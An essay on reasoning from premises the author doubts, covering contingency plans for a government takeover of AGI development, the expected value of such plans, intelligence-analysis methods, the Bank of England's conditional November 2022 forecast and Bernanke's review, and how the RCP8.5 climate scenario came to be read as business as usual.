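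She also expects that a project following her rules would have to pause, because nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. The pause is the hardest part of the plan to believe, because she expects the government to start such a project to beat its adversaries to AGI. An estimate of the plan's benefit should therefore allow for the chance that officials ignore it. If following the plan would produce 1,000 units of benefit, and officials have a one in ten chance of following it, the expected benefit if the government takes over is 100 units.

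### Premises that the authors hope will come true

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a different premise, that several governments develop AGI together. Its main proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. The United States would run the project day to day, and other countries would have real influence over only a few decisions. The proposal tentatively treats an international project as feasible and desirable, though Forethought warns that the specifics are almost certainly wrong. Calling the project feasible doesn't make it likely, since governments may be able to set it up and still almost certainly never do so. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* attributes most of the gains to the project having a monopoly on developing AGI and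 making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Identifying these two features makes the conditional conclusion easier to use, because readers can see that it would not apply to an international project that lacked either one.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, from 2030 to 2040. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls this course Plan A and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one that is "plausible enough to aim for". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a deal between the major powers and a slowdown that each side can verify. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and share everything except their model weights, so Plan A would not centralise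 AI in one project. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list. By the time of an interview for Lawfare, Kokotajlo had changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. The recommendation can stand regardless, just as a doctor can advise a patient to stop smoking while doubting that he will. In a separate interview, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) asked Kokotajlo about the most likely alternatives to Plan A, which a reader who doubts the premise most needs to know.

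One reader of the scenario objected that its assumptions were far-fetched because they had the United States making only good decisions. That would be a nearly decisive objection to a forecast, but it is incomplete as an objection to a recommendation, because the value of recommending something depends on how much the recommendation changes its chances. Suppose adopting Plan A would produce 300 units of value and campaigning for it would use up 1. The campaign is worthwhile if it raises the probability of adoption by more than a third of a percentage point, whether that probability starts at 1 per cent or 40 per cent. The critic could still argue that no campaign would raise it by that much.

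The critic could also argue that governments would adopt a bad version. Other readers worried that whoever controlled the pace of AI could create an artificial shortage for profit, or that an agency hunting for illegal data centres would violate civil liberties. If a good version does 300 units of good and a bad one does 200 units of harm, raising the chance of adoption helps only if more than 40 per cent of that added chance goes to the good version. I think this is the better form of the objection because it applies even if the campaign succeeds.

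A different reader, who regards AI as a normal technology, rejected the plan's premise but accepted its conditional conclusion. He did not expect a series of models so alarming that the American government would think it was losing control of the situation, but he thought that if this happened, humanity could do much worse than Plan A. Another sceptic said in advance that he would support some kind of international agreement if AI pushed economic growth above 10 per cent a year, put more than 20 per cent of workers out of a job, or proved to be a far greater security threat than anything so far. Stating such conditions lets people check later whether the premise has come true.

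### Two methods from intelligence work

Intelligence analysts have standard methods for writing about events they consider unlikely. Two of them appear in both a U.S. Army manual (2020) and the CIA's *Tradecraft Primer*.

High-impact/low-probability analysis begins when new and often fragmentary evidence suggests that an unexpected event might happen after all. For a government takeover of AI, this could be a leaked draft of an executive order. The analyst then works forwards:

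1. Define the outcome clearly enough to justify studying something so unlikely, for example "the government takes sole control of frontier AI training".
2. Describe one or more plausible paths to it, in precise terms.
3. Add triggers where they fit, such as a natural disaster or political turmoil.
4. Brainstorm plausible but unpredictable events that could suddenly speed things up.
5. List indicators for each path, and check them regularly.
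6. Identify what could prevent a bad outcome or encourage a good one.

Analysts can use "What if?" analysis to challenge a firm belief that something won't happen, even without new evidence. They state the conventional view, then assume that the event has already happened and explain how. They choose triggering events, build a chain of reasoning from logic and evidence, and work backwards through what must have occurred at each stage. They also look for more than one path to the event, weigh its good and bad consequences, and list the early signs and keep watching for them.

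Suppose, for instance, that the government took over the leading laboratories in 2029. Congress might have approved the money shortly before. Before that, officials would have lost faith in milder controls, perhaps because a foreign power had stolen a model that a company had promised to protect. An analyst in 2026 can look for evidence of each stage. This approach treats the supposed takeover as evidence of what came before it, so the plan can allow for the crisis that probably led to the takeover.

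The manual gives unusual advice on likelihood. High-impact/low-probability analysis lets analysts study the consequences of an event without arguing about how likely it is. The manual warns them to be careful about communicating likelihoods, because readers who learn that an event is improbable may disregard it. In "what if?" analysis, analysts ask how the event could happen, what its impact would be, and whether it has become more possible, instead of how likely it is. The manual's only safeguard against far-fetched premises here is a warning that analysts may waste time on an inconceivable event.

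The worry about readers is reasonable, but leaving the probability out encourages the opposite mistake. Readers who see only a vivid account of the consequences may prepare for a one-in-a-thousand event as though it were one in ten. Combining likelihood and importance in one phrase doesn't help either. The 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran, reproduced in Foreknowledge (2012), explains that phrases such as "we cannot rule out" refer to unlikely events whose consequences make them worth mentioning. A reader of "we cannot rule out nationalisation" can't tell whether the author thinks it fairly likely and fairly serious, or very unlikely and catastrophic. An analyst could avoid both mistakes by stating the probability and the consequences separately but close together.

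Writing a scenario can also distort the writer's judgement. According to *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, constructing a detailed scenario makes an event easier to imagine and so makes it seem more likely, and CIA analysts who used techniques for studying unlikely events have experienced this. Psychologists have found similar effects when they ask people to imagine events. One precaution is to write down a probability before starting the scenario. If the analyst later raises it, she should be able to point to new evidence or a path she had overlooked, not just a clearer picture of the takeover.

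There is little evidence on whether the two methods improve analysis. Their supporters argue that writing out each step makes the reasoning visible and biases easier to catch. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the judgements of analysts who used a method with those of similar analysts who did not. Accuracy would be hard to score for events as rare as a takeover of AI development, so it would be more practical to check whether a method helps analysts notice warning signs or consider more outcomes.

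### Whether a plan is worth its cost

A plan that is useful only if its premise comes true is worth writing when

probability of the premise × benefit of the plan > cost of the plan

Suppose a takeover has a 4 per cent chance of happening, a plan for it would bring a benefit of 100 if it did, and writing the plan costs 3. The expected benefit is 0.04 × 100 = 4, which exceeds the cost by 1, so the plan is worth writing.

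With the same numbers, this plan is worth writing only if the chance of a takeover is above 3 per cent. Hastings-Woodhouse's remark that a plausible scenario warrants analysis doesn't include such a threshold, and "plausible" could easily describe a 2 per cent chance. But an author doesn't need an exact probability. Even if experts disagree so much about the future of AI that their estimates range from 5 to 40 per cent, every estimate is high enough to justify writing the plan.

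The benefit should count only what advance planning adds. If officials could work out 70 per cent of the plan's value in the first week after a takeover, writing it beforehand adds only the other 30 per cent, and the expected benefit falls to 1.2. Planning ahead is therefore most valuable for measures that take a long time to carry out. Hastings-Woodhouse cites estimates that chips with built-in controls, which could help verify a treaty, would take about 18 months to reach a convincing prototype and several years to roll out fully. A government that started on them after a takeover might finish too late.

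A plan can also fail the test because the situation it prepares for would be hopeless. MIRI (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks readers to suppose a single project under tight international controls, with all other frontier development banned. These conditions are better than the ones Hastings-Woodhouse assumes, yet MIRI still thinks by far the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. A reader who agrees with MIRI might put the benefit of Hastings-Woodhouse's plan at 10 instead of 100, which makes its expected value 0.4, too low to justify the plan. That reader could reject the plan while agreeing with her about the chance of a takeover.

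### Could the plan bring about the takeover?

So far the probability of a takeover has been treated as independent of whether anybody writes the plan, but publishing one might raise it. Officials who like the idea but worry about safety might drop their objections once they see a list of safety features. Companies might stop resisting a takeover they have come to see as inevitable. A foreign government might read the plan, expect the United States to carry it out, and start its own project, which would give American officials a reason to centralise.

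Suppose the plan raises the probability of a takeover from 4 to 5 per cent, and an unprepared takeover would leave the world 300 units worse off than no takeover. The expected benefit of the plan rises to 5, because people are more likely to need it. It still costs 3 to write. But the added percentage point of risk costs 0.01 × 300 = 3, so the net value is

5 − 3 − 3 = −1

The plan would improve any takeover that happened, and yet it would be better not to write it.

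The usual reply is that an unplanned takeover would be worse. That is true in this example, where a takeover does 300 units of harm without the plan and 200 with it, but the calculation already includes this difference. The reply succeeds only if the improvement outweighs the harm of making a takeover more likely, which here means the plan must raise the probability by less than half a percentage point. The reply is also stronger if a takeover is fairly likely to begin with. At a starting probability of 10 per cent, the same one-point rise would leave a net value of 11 − 3 − 3 = 5. People who think nationalisation very unlikely therefore have the most reason to worry about influencing its chances, provided the plan would raise the probability by the same amount at either starting point.

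The size of that influence is hard to estimate. Hastings-Woodhouse did not introduce the idea of a national AGI project; a US government commission on China had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024. One more paper on the subject would probably change the probability by less than a percentage point. The direction is also uncertain, because an official who wants to beat China to AGI may lose interest on reading that a responsible project would have to pause. If the plan lowered the probability from 4 to 3 per cent, its net value would be 3 − 3 + 3 = 3, three times its value if it had no influence.

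If a plan makes its premise more likely, that influence is good when the premise is desirable. The AI Futures Project wants its readers to make Plan A more likely, so it would be odd to criticise the scenario as self-fulfilling. The same criticism of Hastings-Woodhouse might be reasonable, because she doesn't claim that centralisation would be good. She says she takes no position, which tells readers how to interpret her work but doesn't prevent them from using it to argue for a takeover.

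Hastings-Woodhouse sees a related danger inside the project itself, where the teams building the American system could use exaggerated reports of Chinese progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that inaccurate reports of German and Soviet progress had made them reckless. She therefore wants to separate the office that tracks Chinese AI from the teams that build the American system. If the United States sped up because of a false report and China responded, the report would come true. She also notes in passing that forecasts produced by AI could become self-fulfilling. Both risks are reasons to separate the people who estimate an event's probability from those who would gain from it.

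An author who worries that a plan for handling a takeover will encourage one can show it only to officials. But then outside experts can't find its mistakes, and if it leaked, a secret plan for taking over an industry might cause more alarm than a public one. It may be better to publish the plan and include the strongest reasons against a takeover.

### Measures that help with or without a takeover

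An author can sidestep much of this difficulty by choosing measures that don't depend on the premise. If a measure is worth b₁ when the premise holds and b₀ when it fails, and p is the probability of the premise, its net value is

p × b₁ + (1 − p) × b₀ − cost

Suppose better tests for dangerous capabilities would be worth 20 with or without a takeover, and cost 3. Their net value is 17. The plan that brings a benefit of 100 only after a takeover has a net value of 1. If the government could afford just one of them, the plan would be the better choice only if the chance of a takeover were more than 20 per cent. If it can afford both, it should fund both, because each is worth more than it costs.

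Several of Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals would be useful even if private companies kept control:

| Proposal | Use without a centralised project |
|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | companies and regulators need them too |
| Technology for verifying limits on AI | any international agreement would need it |
| Stronger protection for whistleblowers | Congress could extend it to staff at private laboratories |
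| Plans for the theft of model weights or a Chinese AGI | either could happen while AI is in private hands |
| A board that approves the project's training runs | little, unless Congress turned it into a licensing body |

She points out that the government could speed up research on testing before any project exists, by giving its AI safety institute enough money. Researchers could also work on verification outside the core project, with less secrecy and with help from other countries. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways of monitoring nuclear explosions while they were still competing in weapons.

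A measure can help under one premise and do harm under another. People who regard AI as a normal technology make this point about limits on the spread of powerful models. Such limits might contain a superintelligence, but if none is coming, they mainly concentrate the market in a few companies. Openly available models have the opposite advantages and risks, while transparency helps in either case. As an example, a measure might do 100 units of good if a takeover happens and 5 units of harm if it doesn't. It would look attractive to somebody who considers only the takeover, but if the chance of a takeover is 4 per cent, its expected value is 0.04 × 100 − 0.96 × 5 = −0.8, before counting the cost of the measure.

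Preparation can also proceed in stages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concedes that governments will not adopt its proposal tomorrow, and lays out steps towards the full agreement. Contingency plans can work the same way if they use the indicators from the intelligence methods. Suppose a government writes an outline for 0.5 and spends the remaining 2.5 only if it sees warning signs. If the signs appear before every takeover, and in a further 6 per cent of cases, where no takeover follows, the government will finish the plan 10 per cent of the time. The expected cost is 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.75 instead of 3, and the net value rises from 1 to 3.25. If half of all takeovers came without warning, and the outline alone were useless, the net value would fall to 1.3, still slightly better than writing the whole plan at once.

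Some takeovers and other emergencies will come without warning, though. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, argues that intelligence agencies can't avoid every surprise and should develop "contingency intelligence" for dealing with the aftermath. Such preparation doesn't have to depend on a single premise. If a team of experts would be useful in any of ten emergencies, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of happening, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34 per cent.

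Some measures are still worth preparing even though they would be useless without a takeover. The legal text for Hastings-Woodhouse's board is a good candidate. A few lawyers and engineers could draft it cheaply now, whereas a government in a crisis might have no time to decide who should sit on the board and what it may forbid. The text would also constrain a takeover more than ease it, so it is unlikely to make one much more attractive. A detailed manual for seizing the companies' computing power would be harder to justify, because a government could use it without adopting any of the safeguards.

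## The Bank of England's forecast of November 2022

Nobody can yet check Hastings-Woodhouse's advice on running a centralised AGI project, because no government has set one up. Central banks also reason from premises they doubt, but they can compare their conclusions with events within a few years. In November 2022 the Bank of England projected a two-year recession on the assumption that interest rates would follow a path it considered too high. Rates then stayed close to that path, but the long recession did not happen.

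### Why a central bank has to assume a path

The Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets the UK's main interest rate, called Bank Rate, to keep consumer price inflation at 2 per cent. Higher rates encourage people to save instead of spending, which slows price rises, but only after a long delay. The committee therefore has to look two or three years ahead. Inflation at that distance depends partly on rates the committee has not yet set, and those rates will depend on inflation. A forecaster can break this circle in several ways:

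- Hold the interest rate at its current level.
- Use the path that financial markets expect.
- Use the path that the policymakers themselves expect.
- Let a model raise or lower the rate in response to the inflation it predicts.

The Bank bases its central projection on the market path, which it calculates from the prices of contracts on future interest rates, and publishes a second projection with the rate held constant. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, explains the choice in his review for the Bank, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024). With the market path, he writes, the committee does not have to take a public position on future rates, and staff can apply it without consulting the members at length.

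The Bank's central projection is conditional on a path for interest rates and on other assumptions. The Bank also assumes that the government will carry out its announced tax and spending plans, that energy prices will follow the futures markets, and that the pound will follow a path set by a formula.

### The two projections

The market path was unusually unstable in the autumn of 2022, when the government's tax plans caused turmoil in the market for its debt. According to the governor's opening remarks in *Monetary Policy Report Press Conference* (Bailey, 2022), markets in August expected Bank Rate to peak at about 3 per cent. The expected peak was 5 per cent on 22 September and nearly 6.5 per cent five days later. The Bank normally averages market prices over 15 working days, but this time it used only the seven ending on 25 October, which gave a peak of about 5.25 per cent. By the day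 before publication, the expected peak had fallen to about 4.75 per cent, so the premise was out of date when the Bank published its conclusions.

On 3 November the committee raised Bank Rate from 2.25 to 3 per cent. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2022) set out what would happen under each path for interest rates and included the average views of outside forecasters.

| | Market path, peaking near 5.25% | Bank Rate held at 3% | Outside forecasters |
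|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | falls until mid-2024 | still falling at the end of 2023, but a much shallower recession | falls 0.2% in the year to late 2023, then grows |
| Inflation, end of 2024 | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Inflation, end of 2025 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Unemployment, end of 2025 | 6.4% | about 1.25 points lower | 4.5% |

The report puts the peak of the market path in the third quarter of 2023, while Bailey put it in the second. The other headline figures in his remarks match the report. On the market path, GDP would fall by 1.5 per cent in 2023 and 1 per cent in 2024.

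The central projection showed that if interest rates followed the market path, inflation would fall to zero, far below the committee's target of 2 per cent. A sensible committee would not let that happen, so the projection was in effect an argument against its own premise. The majority said further rate increases might be needed, "albeit to a peak lower than priced into financial markets", and Bailey told reporters that the committee "does not follow the market".

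The Bank did not say what peak it expected instead, or how likely it thought the market path was. "Lower than priced into financial markets" could mean lower than the 5.25 per cent in the projection or lower than the 4.75 per cent that markets were pricing in that week. The second projection, which held rates at 3 per cent, did not show what peak the Bank expected either. In it, inflation fell to 0.8 per cent by the end of 2025, which, taken literally, suggested the Bank had already raised rates enough. The committee still expected to raise them further because it thought inflation was more likely to exceed the projections than to fall short of them.

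### The headlines and the Bank's own wording

News outlets varied widely in how they reported the condition. Bloomberg's *BOE Hikes by 75 Basis Points But Rejects Market Rate Path* (2022) led with the Bank's doubts about the market path and explained that following that path would bring a two-year recession. The World Socialist Web Site, which opposed the increase, omitted the condition from its headline, *Bank of England lifts rates and forecasts "prolonged" recession* (Beams, 2022). The headline of London Loves Business' *MPC report implies bank rate will peak below 5%* (2022) continued with "amid threat of long recession". It thus paired the lower peak implied by the Bank's comments with the recession the Bank had projected for a higher peak, although the article itself attributed the recession to the market path.

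The Bank was partly responsible for the misleading headlines. In the second sentence of its chapter on the economic outlook, it said that the economy "is expected to be in recession for a prolonged period", and it mentioned the market path only in the next sentence, in connection with inflation. Bailey said that in the committee's "best collective judgement" GDP would continue to fall throughout 2023 and into 2024. He then explained that the committee would not pursue a path that drove inflation far below the target, so a reporter who quoted only his first statement could be accurate and still mislead readers.

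Bailey's answer to a reporter's question was harder to follow. Bernanke quotes him as saying that the Bank's best view of the right rate was "nearer to the constant rate curve than the market curve is". That means only that the Bank's preferred path was lower than the market's, which would be true whether it peaked at 3.5 per cent or at 5. Ben Broadbent, a deputy governor, said more clearly that Bank Rate was unlikely to have to go as far as 5.25 per cent, according to MNI's *BOE WATCH*.

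### Bank Rate reaches 5.25 per cent

Bank Rate reached 5.25 per cent in August 2023, in the quarter in which the market path peaked. The committee kept it there for a year, and by the end of 2024 it was 4.75 per cent, compared with 4.7 on the path. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for February records a rate of 3.75 per cent after six cuts, somewhat below the path. The forecasting workshop's questions become void if their condition fails, but here the condition about interest rates came true, at least approximately, so it was possible to check the conclusion.

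The economy did much better than the Bank had projected. Official figures show that GDP dipped slightly in the second half of 2023, but rose by less than half a per cent over the full year and by about 1 per cent in 2024. Relative to 2022, output in 2024 was therefore about 4 per cent higher than in the Bank's central projection. Inflation was 3.4 per cent in December 2025, whereas the Bank had projected zero.

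The committee's comment about a lower peak was also conditional on the economy developing broadly as projected. The committee had promised to "respond forcefully" if inflation proved more persistent. Inflation did prove persistent, and the committee raised rates further than it had expected. So the increase was partly a sign that the economy was not behaving as the projection assumed.

The Bank treated the higher path for interest rates as an intervention, so it kept its existing view of the economy. Someone who learned in 2023 that the committee had set rates at 5.25 per cent should have treated that decision as evidence about the economy and revised that view.

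Suppose inflation has a 40 per cent chance of proving stubborn because people keep spending. The committee raises the rate to 5.25 per cent with probability 0.6 if inflation is stubborn and 0.1 if it fades. At that rate, a long recession has a 20 per cent chance if inflation is stubborn and a 90 per cent chance if it fades. If the committee simply imposed 5.25 per cent, the chance of a long recession would be

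0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62

But learning that the committee chose 5.25 per cent raises the chance of stubborn inflation to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.06), or 80 per cent. The chance of a long recession is then

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34

On these figures, a long recession is unlikely once the committee has chosen the higher rate, so the absence of one is weaker evidence against the Bank's projection than it first appears.

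### Explaining the missing recession

Bernanke writes that the projection of a long recession resulted largely from a market path for interest rates that was probably higher than the committee expected. This explains why the projection differed from the committee's own outlook, but it can't explain why it was wrong, since rates did follow that path.

The Bank may have overestimated the effect of higher rates, but that would account for less than a quarter of its error on inflation. Even if raising the rate above 3 per cent had no effect on inflation, the right projection for the end of 2025 would have been 0.8 per cent, the Bank's figure with rates held at 3 per cent. That is still 2.6 points below the actual 3.4. The Bank also projected a recession even with rates held at 3 per cent, so a mistake about the later increases can't be the only reason it was too gloomy about growth.

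The Bank could also have misjudged the effect of increases it had already made, since it had raised the rate from 0.1 to 3 per cent in less than a year. According to the 2022 report, the effects might arrive late because fewer households had floating-rate mortgages than in earlier downturns. About a quarter of outstanding mortgages were due to come off their fixed rates between late 2022 and the end of 2023, which meant that many other borrowers would not pay more until later. If this delay was the main problem, the Bank could have been right about the total effect of its increases but wrong about their timing.

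Another explanation for the error is that the projection assumed particular paths for energy prices and fiscal policy. The Bank assumed that wholesale gas would cost 356 pence per therm at the end of 2023, but it turned out far cheaper. The report estimates that if household energy bills were £500 a year lower than assumed for 18 months, annual GDP growth would be about 0.2 percentage points higher at the end of the first year and hardly affected after that. Doubling this estimate for bills £1,000 lower gives 0.4 points. The central projection for growth in 2023 was too low by nearly 2 points, so on the Bank's figures cheaper household energy can explain only a modest part of the error. Cheaper energy for businesses and Britain's trading partners probably also helped growth, but the estimate does not cover these effects.

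The projection also left out the Autumn Statement, a set of tax and spending decisions that the government was due to announce two weeks later. Its effect is harder to isolate. The Bank estimated that the energy support schemes raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent by the end of the forecast, and that other recent measures raised demand by about 0.2 per cent. Changes of a similar size would matter, but closing a gap of 4 per cent would take several of them in the same direction.

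Later revisions to official statistics probably matter least. Statisticians revise GDP growth for years, and a change of a tenth or two of a percentage point can turn a slight fall into a slight rise, which could decide whether two bad quarters count as a recession. But such revisions are too small to turn the Bank's projected fall of 1.5 per cent in 2023 into growth.

The rest of the forecast error probably came from a mixture of stronger household spending, a stronger labour market and mistakes in the Bank's models. The report had named the first two as risks. Outside forecasters were much closer on growth, and none expected GDP to fall by as much as the Bank's 1.9 per cent in the year to late 2023. It is hard to tell from this whether their models were better than the Bank's, because the forecasters probably assumed different interest rates, energy prices and fiscal policies. Some may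 have been right about growth while expecting interest rates to rise less than they did.

The Bank has since begun to separate these causes in a regular publication. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compares forecasts using only the data available when the Bank made them, and allows for conditioning assumptions and later shocks to focus on errors in the models and analysis. This is a good way to judge conditional forecasts, because otherwise a forecaster who had a good model but a failed premise could look worse than a lucky one with a bad model.

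### Bernanke's recommendations

Bernanke was also concerned about earlier forecasts. In February 2021 the Bank projected high unemployment because it had to assume that the government's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of idle workers during the pandemic, was about to end. Most people expected the government to renew the scheme. In August 2022 the Bank projected high inflation and a long recession, assuming that the government would do nothing about household energy bills.

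He also lists technical problems with the market path. The prices behind it include a premium for risk, so they aren't pure forecasts, and they are at least a week old when the committee meets. They reflect the average of the outcomes investors consider possible, whereas the Bank's central projection describes the most likely outcome. If the committee's decision surprises investors, the path changes as soon as the Bank announces it.

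His review makes twelve recommendations, several of which deal with conditional forecasts:

- **Less emphasis on the central projection.** The committee should warn readers very clearly when it disagrees with the assumptions, and change them where it has the discretion to do so.
- **More scenarios.** The committee should regularly compare the effects of different rate paths and of risks such as higher energy prices, and publish the most informative comparisons.
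- **A shorter summary.** The four summaries that Bernanke counted averaged 920 words, about twice as long as those of other central banks, and their figures drew attention to the central projection.
- **No more fan charts.** These charts surround a projection with shaded bands that should contain the outcome on 90 out of 100 occasions. Bernanke found that committee members adjusted the bands with little evidence, which gave a false sense of precision.

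The Bank labels its fan charts as conditional on its assumptions, but it bases their width on past forecast errors, some of which arose because the assumptions behind those forecasts were wrong. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the shaded area represents uncertainty about the economy if the assumptions hold and how much represents uncertainty about the assumptions themselves.

Bernanke wants explanations and qualifiers "sufficient to penetrate media coverage". He cites Bailey's remarks in November 2022 as an instructive example of how to emphasise the condition. But the response to those remarks shows how difficult this is, because some readers saw only a headline about a recession even though Bailey devoted part of his speech to the condition.

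The central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand avoid the problem by publishing forecasts of their own policy rates and basing their economic forecasts on them. Their staff told the review that markets treat the rate forecasts as forecasts and not as promises. Bernanke deferred the question of whether the Bank should do the same. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) takes a firmer position, favouring forecasts in which the model determines the rate if policymakers can't disclose the path they expect. In November 2022, a model that cut rates whenever inflation was heading below 2 per cent would probably not have projected zero inflation.

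### The case for the market path

The central projection conveyed the Bank's message to readers who knew how to interpret it. If the Bank projects inflation below 2 per cent in two or three years' time, investors can infer that it considers the market path for interest rates too high. ABN AMRO's *UK - Dovish BoE sows doubts over rate hike path*, written the day after the announcement, drew this conclusion from the projected recession and low inflation. Bernanke says the signal used to be clearer. Larger shocks have since led the committee to publish projections in which inflation returns to the target slowly, and these are ambiguous.

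Correcting investors' expectations can affect households directly, because expected rates determine the price of fixed-rate mortgages. Pittaway (2026), in *Ignore the rate rise, worry about the forecast*, reports that investors expected higher rates after war broke out in Iran in February 2026, and mortgage rates rose by about a percentage point before the Bank did anything. For a first-time buyer borrowing £220,000, that added about £140 a month. Bailey had a similar effect in mind in 2022, when he said that fixed mortgage rates should not need to rise as they had.

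Publishing its own rate path would have drawbacks for the Bank too. The committee's nine members would have to agree on the path, or the Bank would have to publish a median that might not represent the committee's view. The path would also give investors strong guidance at times when the committee preferred to give none. Fixed rules for the other assumptions have a similar justification, because officials who forecast an unannounced tax cut could appear to be making the government's decision for it.

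The market path also turned out to be a better forecast of interest rates than a path with a lower peak would have been. Bernanke cites an older study which found that, up to 2010, the Bank's forecasts were about equally accurate whether they assumed market rates or constant rates. But he argues that accuracy is not the only issue, because people need to know the outlook on which policymakers base their decisions. That argument is convincing if the forecast is meant to explain a decision, but much weaker if a reader wants the most accurate forecast available.

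Scenarios may also have drawbacks. In Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses from people who follow the Bank professionally, Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price warns that guidance based on scenarios may raise UK risk premia, the extra return investors demand for bearing risk. In their summary, Aikman and Barwell (2026) write that the responses also covered questions the review had left open, including whether the committee should publish its preferred path or let members publish their individual expectations, as the Federal Reserve does.

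### The Bank's practice since the review

The Bank of England (2024) welcomed the review and committed to acting on all twelve recommendations. In October 2025, *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) set out the main changes. The Bank would still publish a central projection, but as one that most of the committee considers "a reasonable baseline". It would add scenarios where appropriate, and from November each member could explain their own views in the minutes. It kept the fan charts for the time being, against Bernanke's advice, but based them only on past forecast errors. The committee would say in words whether it thought inflation was more likely to be above or below the projection.

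When the Bank published its evaluation in January 2026, its projections still rested on market expectations for Bank Rate. In *Evolving UK monetary policy in an evolving world*, Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, had warned against expecting a final answer, describing the improvement of policymaking as a problem with "no clear stopping rule".

In April 2026 the Bank went further than Bernanke had recommended. It replaced its single forecast with three scenarios because of the uncertainty caused by the Iran war (Reuters, 2026). In the least inflationary scenario, energy prices followed the futures markets, households cut their spending sharply, and inflation peaked at a little over 3.5 per cent. Using three scenarios made it hard to mistake one conditional projection for the Bank's prediction, but left readers without a central forecast.

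By July the Bank was again publishing a central projection, along with scenarios. LBC's *Bank holds interest rates as energy and memory chips set to lift inflation* (2026) reported that the outlook for unemployment had improved, but LBC had to choose one of April's scenarios for the comparison. It chose the most positive, in which unemployment was 5.5 per cent in 2027, against 5.3 per cent in the new projection. The improvement would have looked larger against a gloomier scenario.

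In November 2026 the committee raised Bank Rate for the first time in more than three years, from 3.75 to 4 per cent. According to TNOnline's *BoE eleva projeções de inflação e crescimento do Reino Unido* (2026), the Bank projected inflation of 4.0 per cent at the end of 2027, up from 2.1 per cent in its previous projection. It raised the figure partly because the long war had increased energy prices, which the projections take as given.

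## How a high-emissions climate scenario came to be read as a forecast

The Bank of England publishes a new projection every three months, so few people act for long on one they have misread. Climate researchers, however, relied on a single high-emissions scenario, RCP8.5, for more than a decade. Its creators had worked out what would follow from assumptions that put emissions near the top of the published range, but many later authors described the result as the course the world was on.

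### What RCP8.5 specifies

RCP stands for Representative Concentration Pathway. The number in each pathway's name is the extra heating of the planet in 2100, in watts per square metre, compared with pre-industrial times. RCP8.5 is the highest of four pathways, and the others reach about 2.6, 4.5 and 6.

*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a scenario in which the population grows to 12 billion by 2100, incomes rise slowly, and poor countries barely narrow the gap with rich ones. The energy needed per dollar of output falls by only 0.5 per cent a year, half the historical rate. By the end of the century, people use almost three times as much energy as in 2000. Because clean technology improves slowly, they burn almost ten times as much coal, and greenhouse gas emissions triple. Governments tighten air-pollution laws but never adopt a climate policy.

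The scenario was mainly intended as an input for CMIP5, a project in which climate modelling groups around the world ran the same experiments ahead of the IPCC's fifth assessment report. Riahi and colleagues also used it as a baseline for testing climate policies. They found it technically possible to bring the heating down to 2.6 watts by avoiding 87 per cent of the century's carbon dioxide emissions. But they made clear that this result depended on the baseline, because a more efficient starting world would have led to a different mix of measures and different costs.

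### How it became "business as usual"

The paper calls RCP8.5 "a high-emission business as usual scenario". Here "business as usual" means that governments adopt no climate policy, and "high-emission" distinguishes RCP8.5 from no-policy scenarios with lower emissions. Later authors often kept "business as usual" but dropped "high-emission". For example, *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a paper about coral reefs, presents RCP2.6 as ambitious mitigation, RCP4.5 and 6.0 as moderate reductions, and RCP8.5 as the "business-as-usual" scenario. By 2019 the label was common in studies of climate impacts, according to *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019).

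RCP8.5 assumes that there is no climate policy, and a reader who knows only the four standard scenarios may infer that the world will follow RCP8.5 without one. The inference is wrong because RCP8.5 is only one possible future without climate policy, and others may have far lower emissions. Hausfather, Peters and Forster's *On the death of RCP8.5* puts the scenario at around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available at the time. Some of the others had total emissions as low as those of RCP4.5.

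The 90th percentile does not mean that RCP8.5 had a 10 per cent chance of being reached or exceeded, even without climate policy. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out that the underlying scenarios were not designed to be equally likely. If 10 out of 100 published scenarios are at least as high as RCP8.5, and researchers then publish 100 moderate ones, its percentile rises from 90 to 95 although nothing has changed in the world.

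Readers who took "business as usual" to mean "what will probably happen" also overlooked the condition that governments would adopt no further climate policy. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that they adopt none, and a 10 per cent chance that emissions reach the level of RCP8.5 in that case. If emissions could not get that high with further policy, the overall chance is 3 per cent. An outcome that unlikely can be well worth studying, but the study's readers need to know how unlikely it is.

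### The dispute over the label

In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (January 2020), Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that cheaper clean energy and levelling coal use were making RCP8.5 less plausible every year, and that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy. According to Scientific American, they also worried that an unreasonably bleak scenario could make the goals of the Paris Agreement look less achievable than they are.

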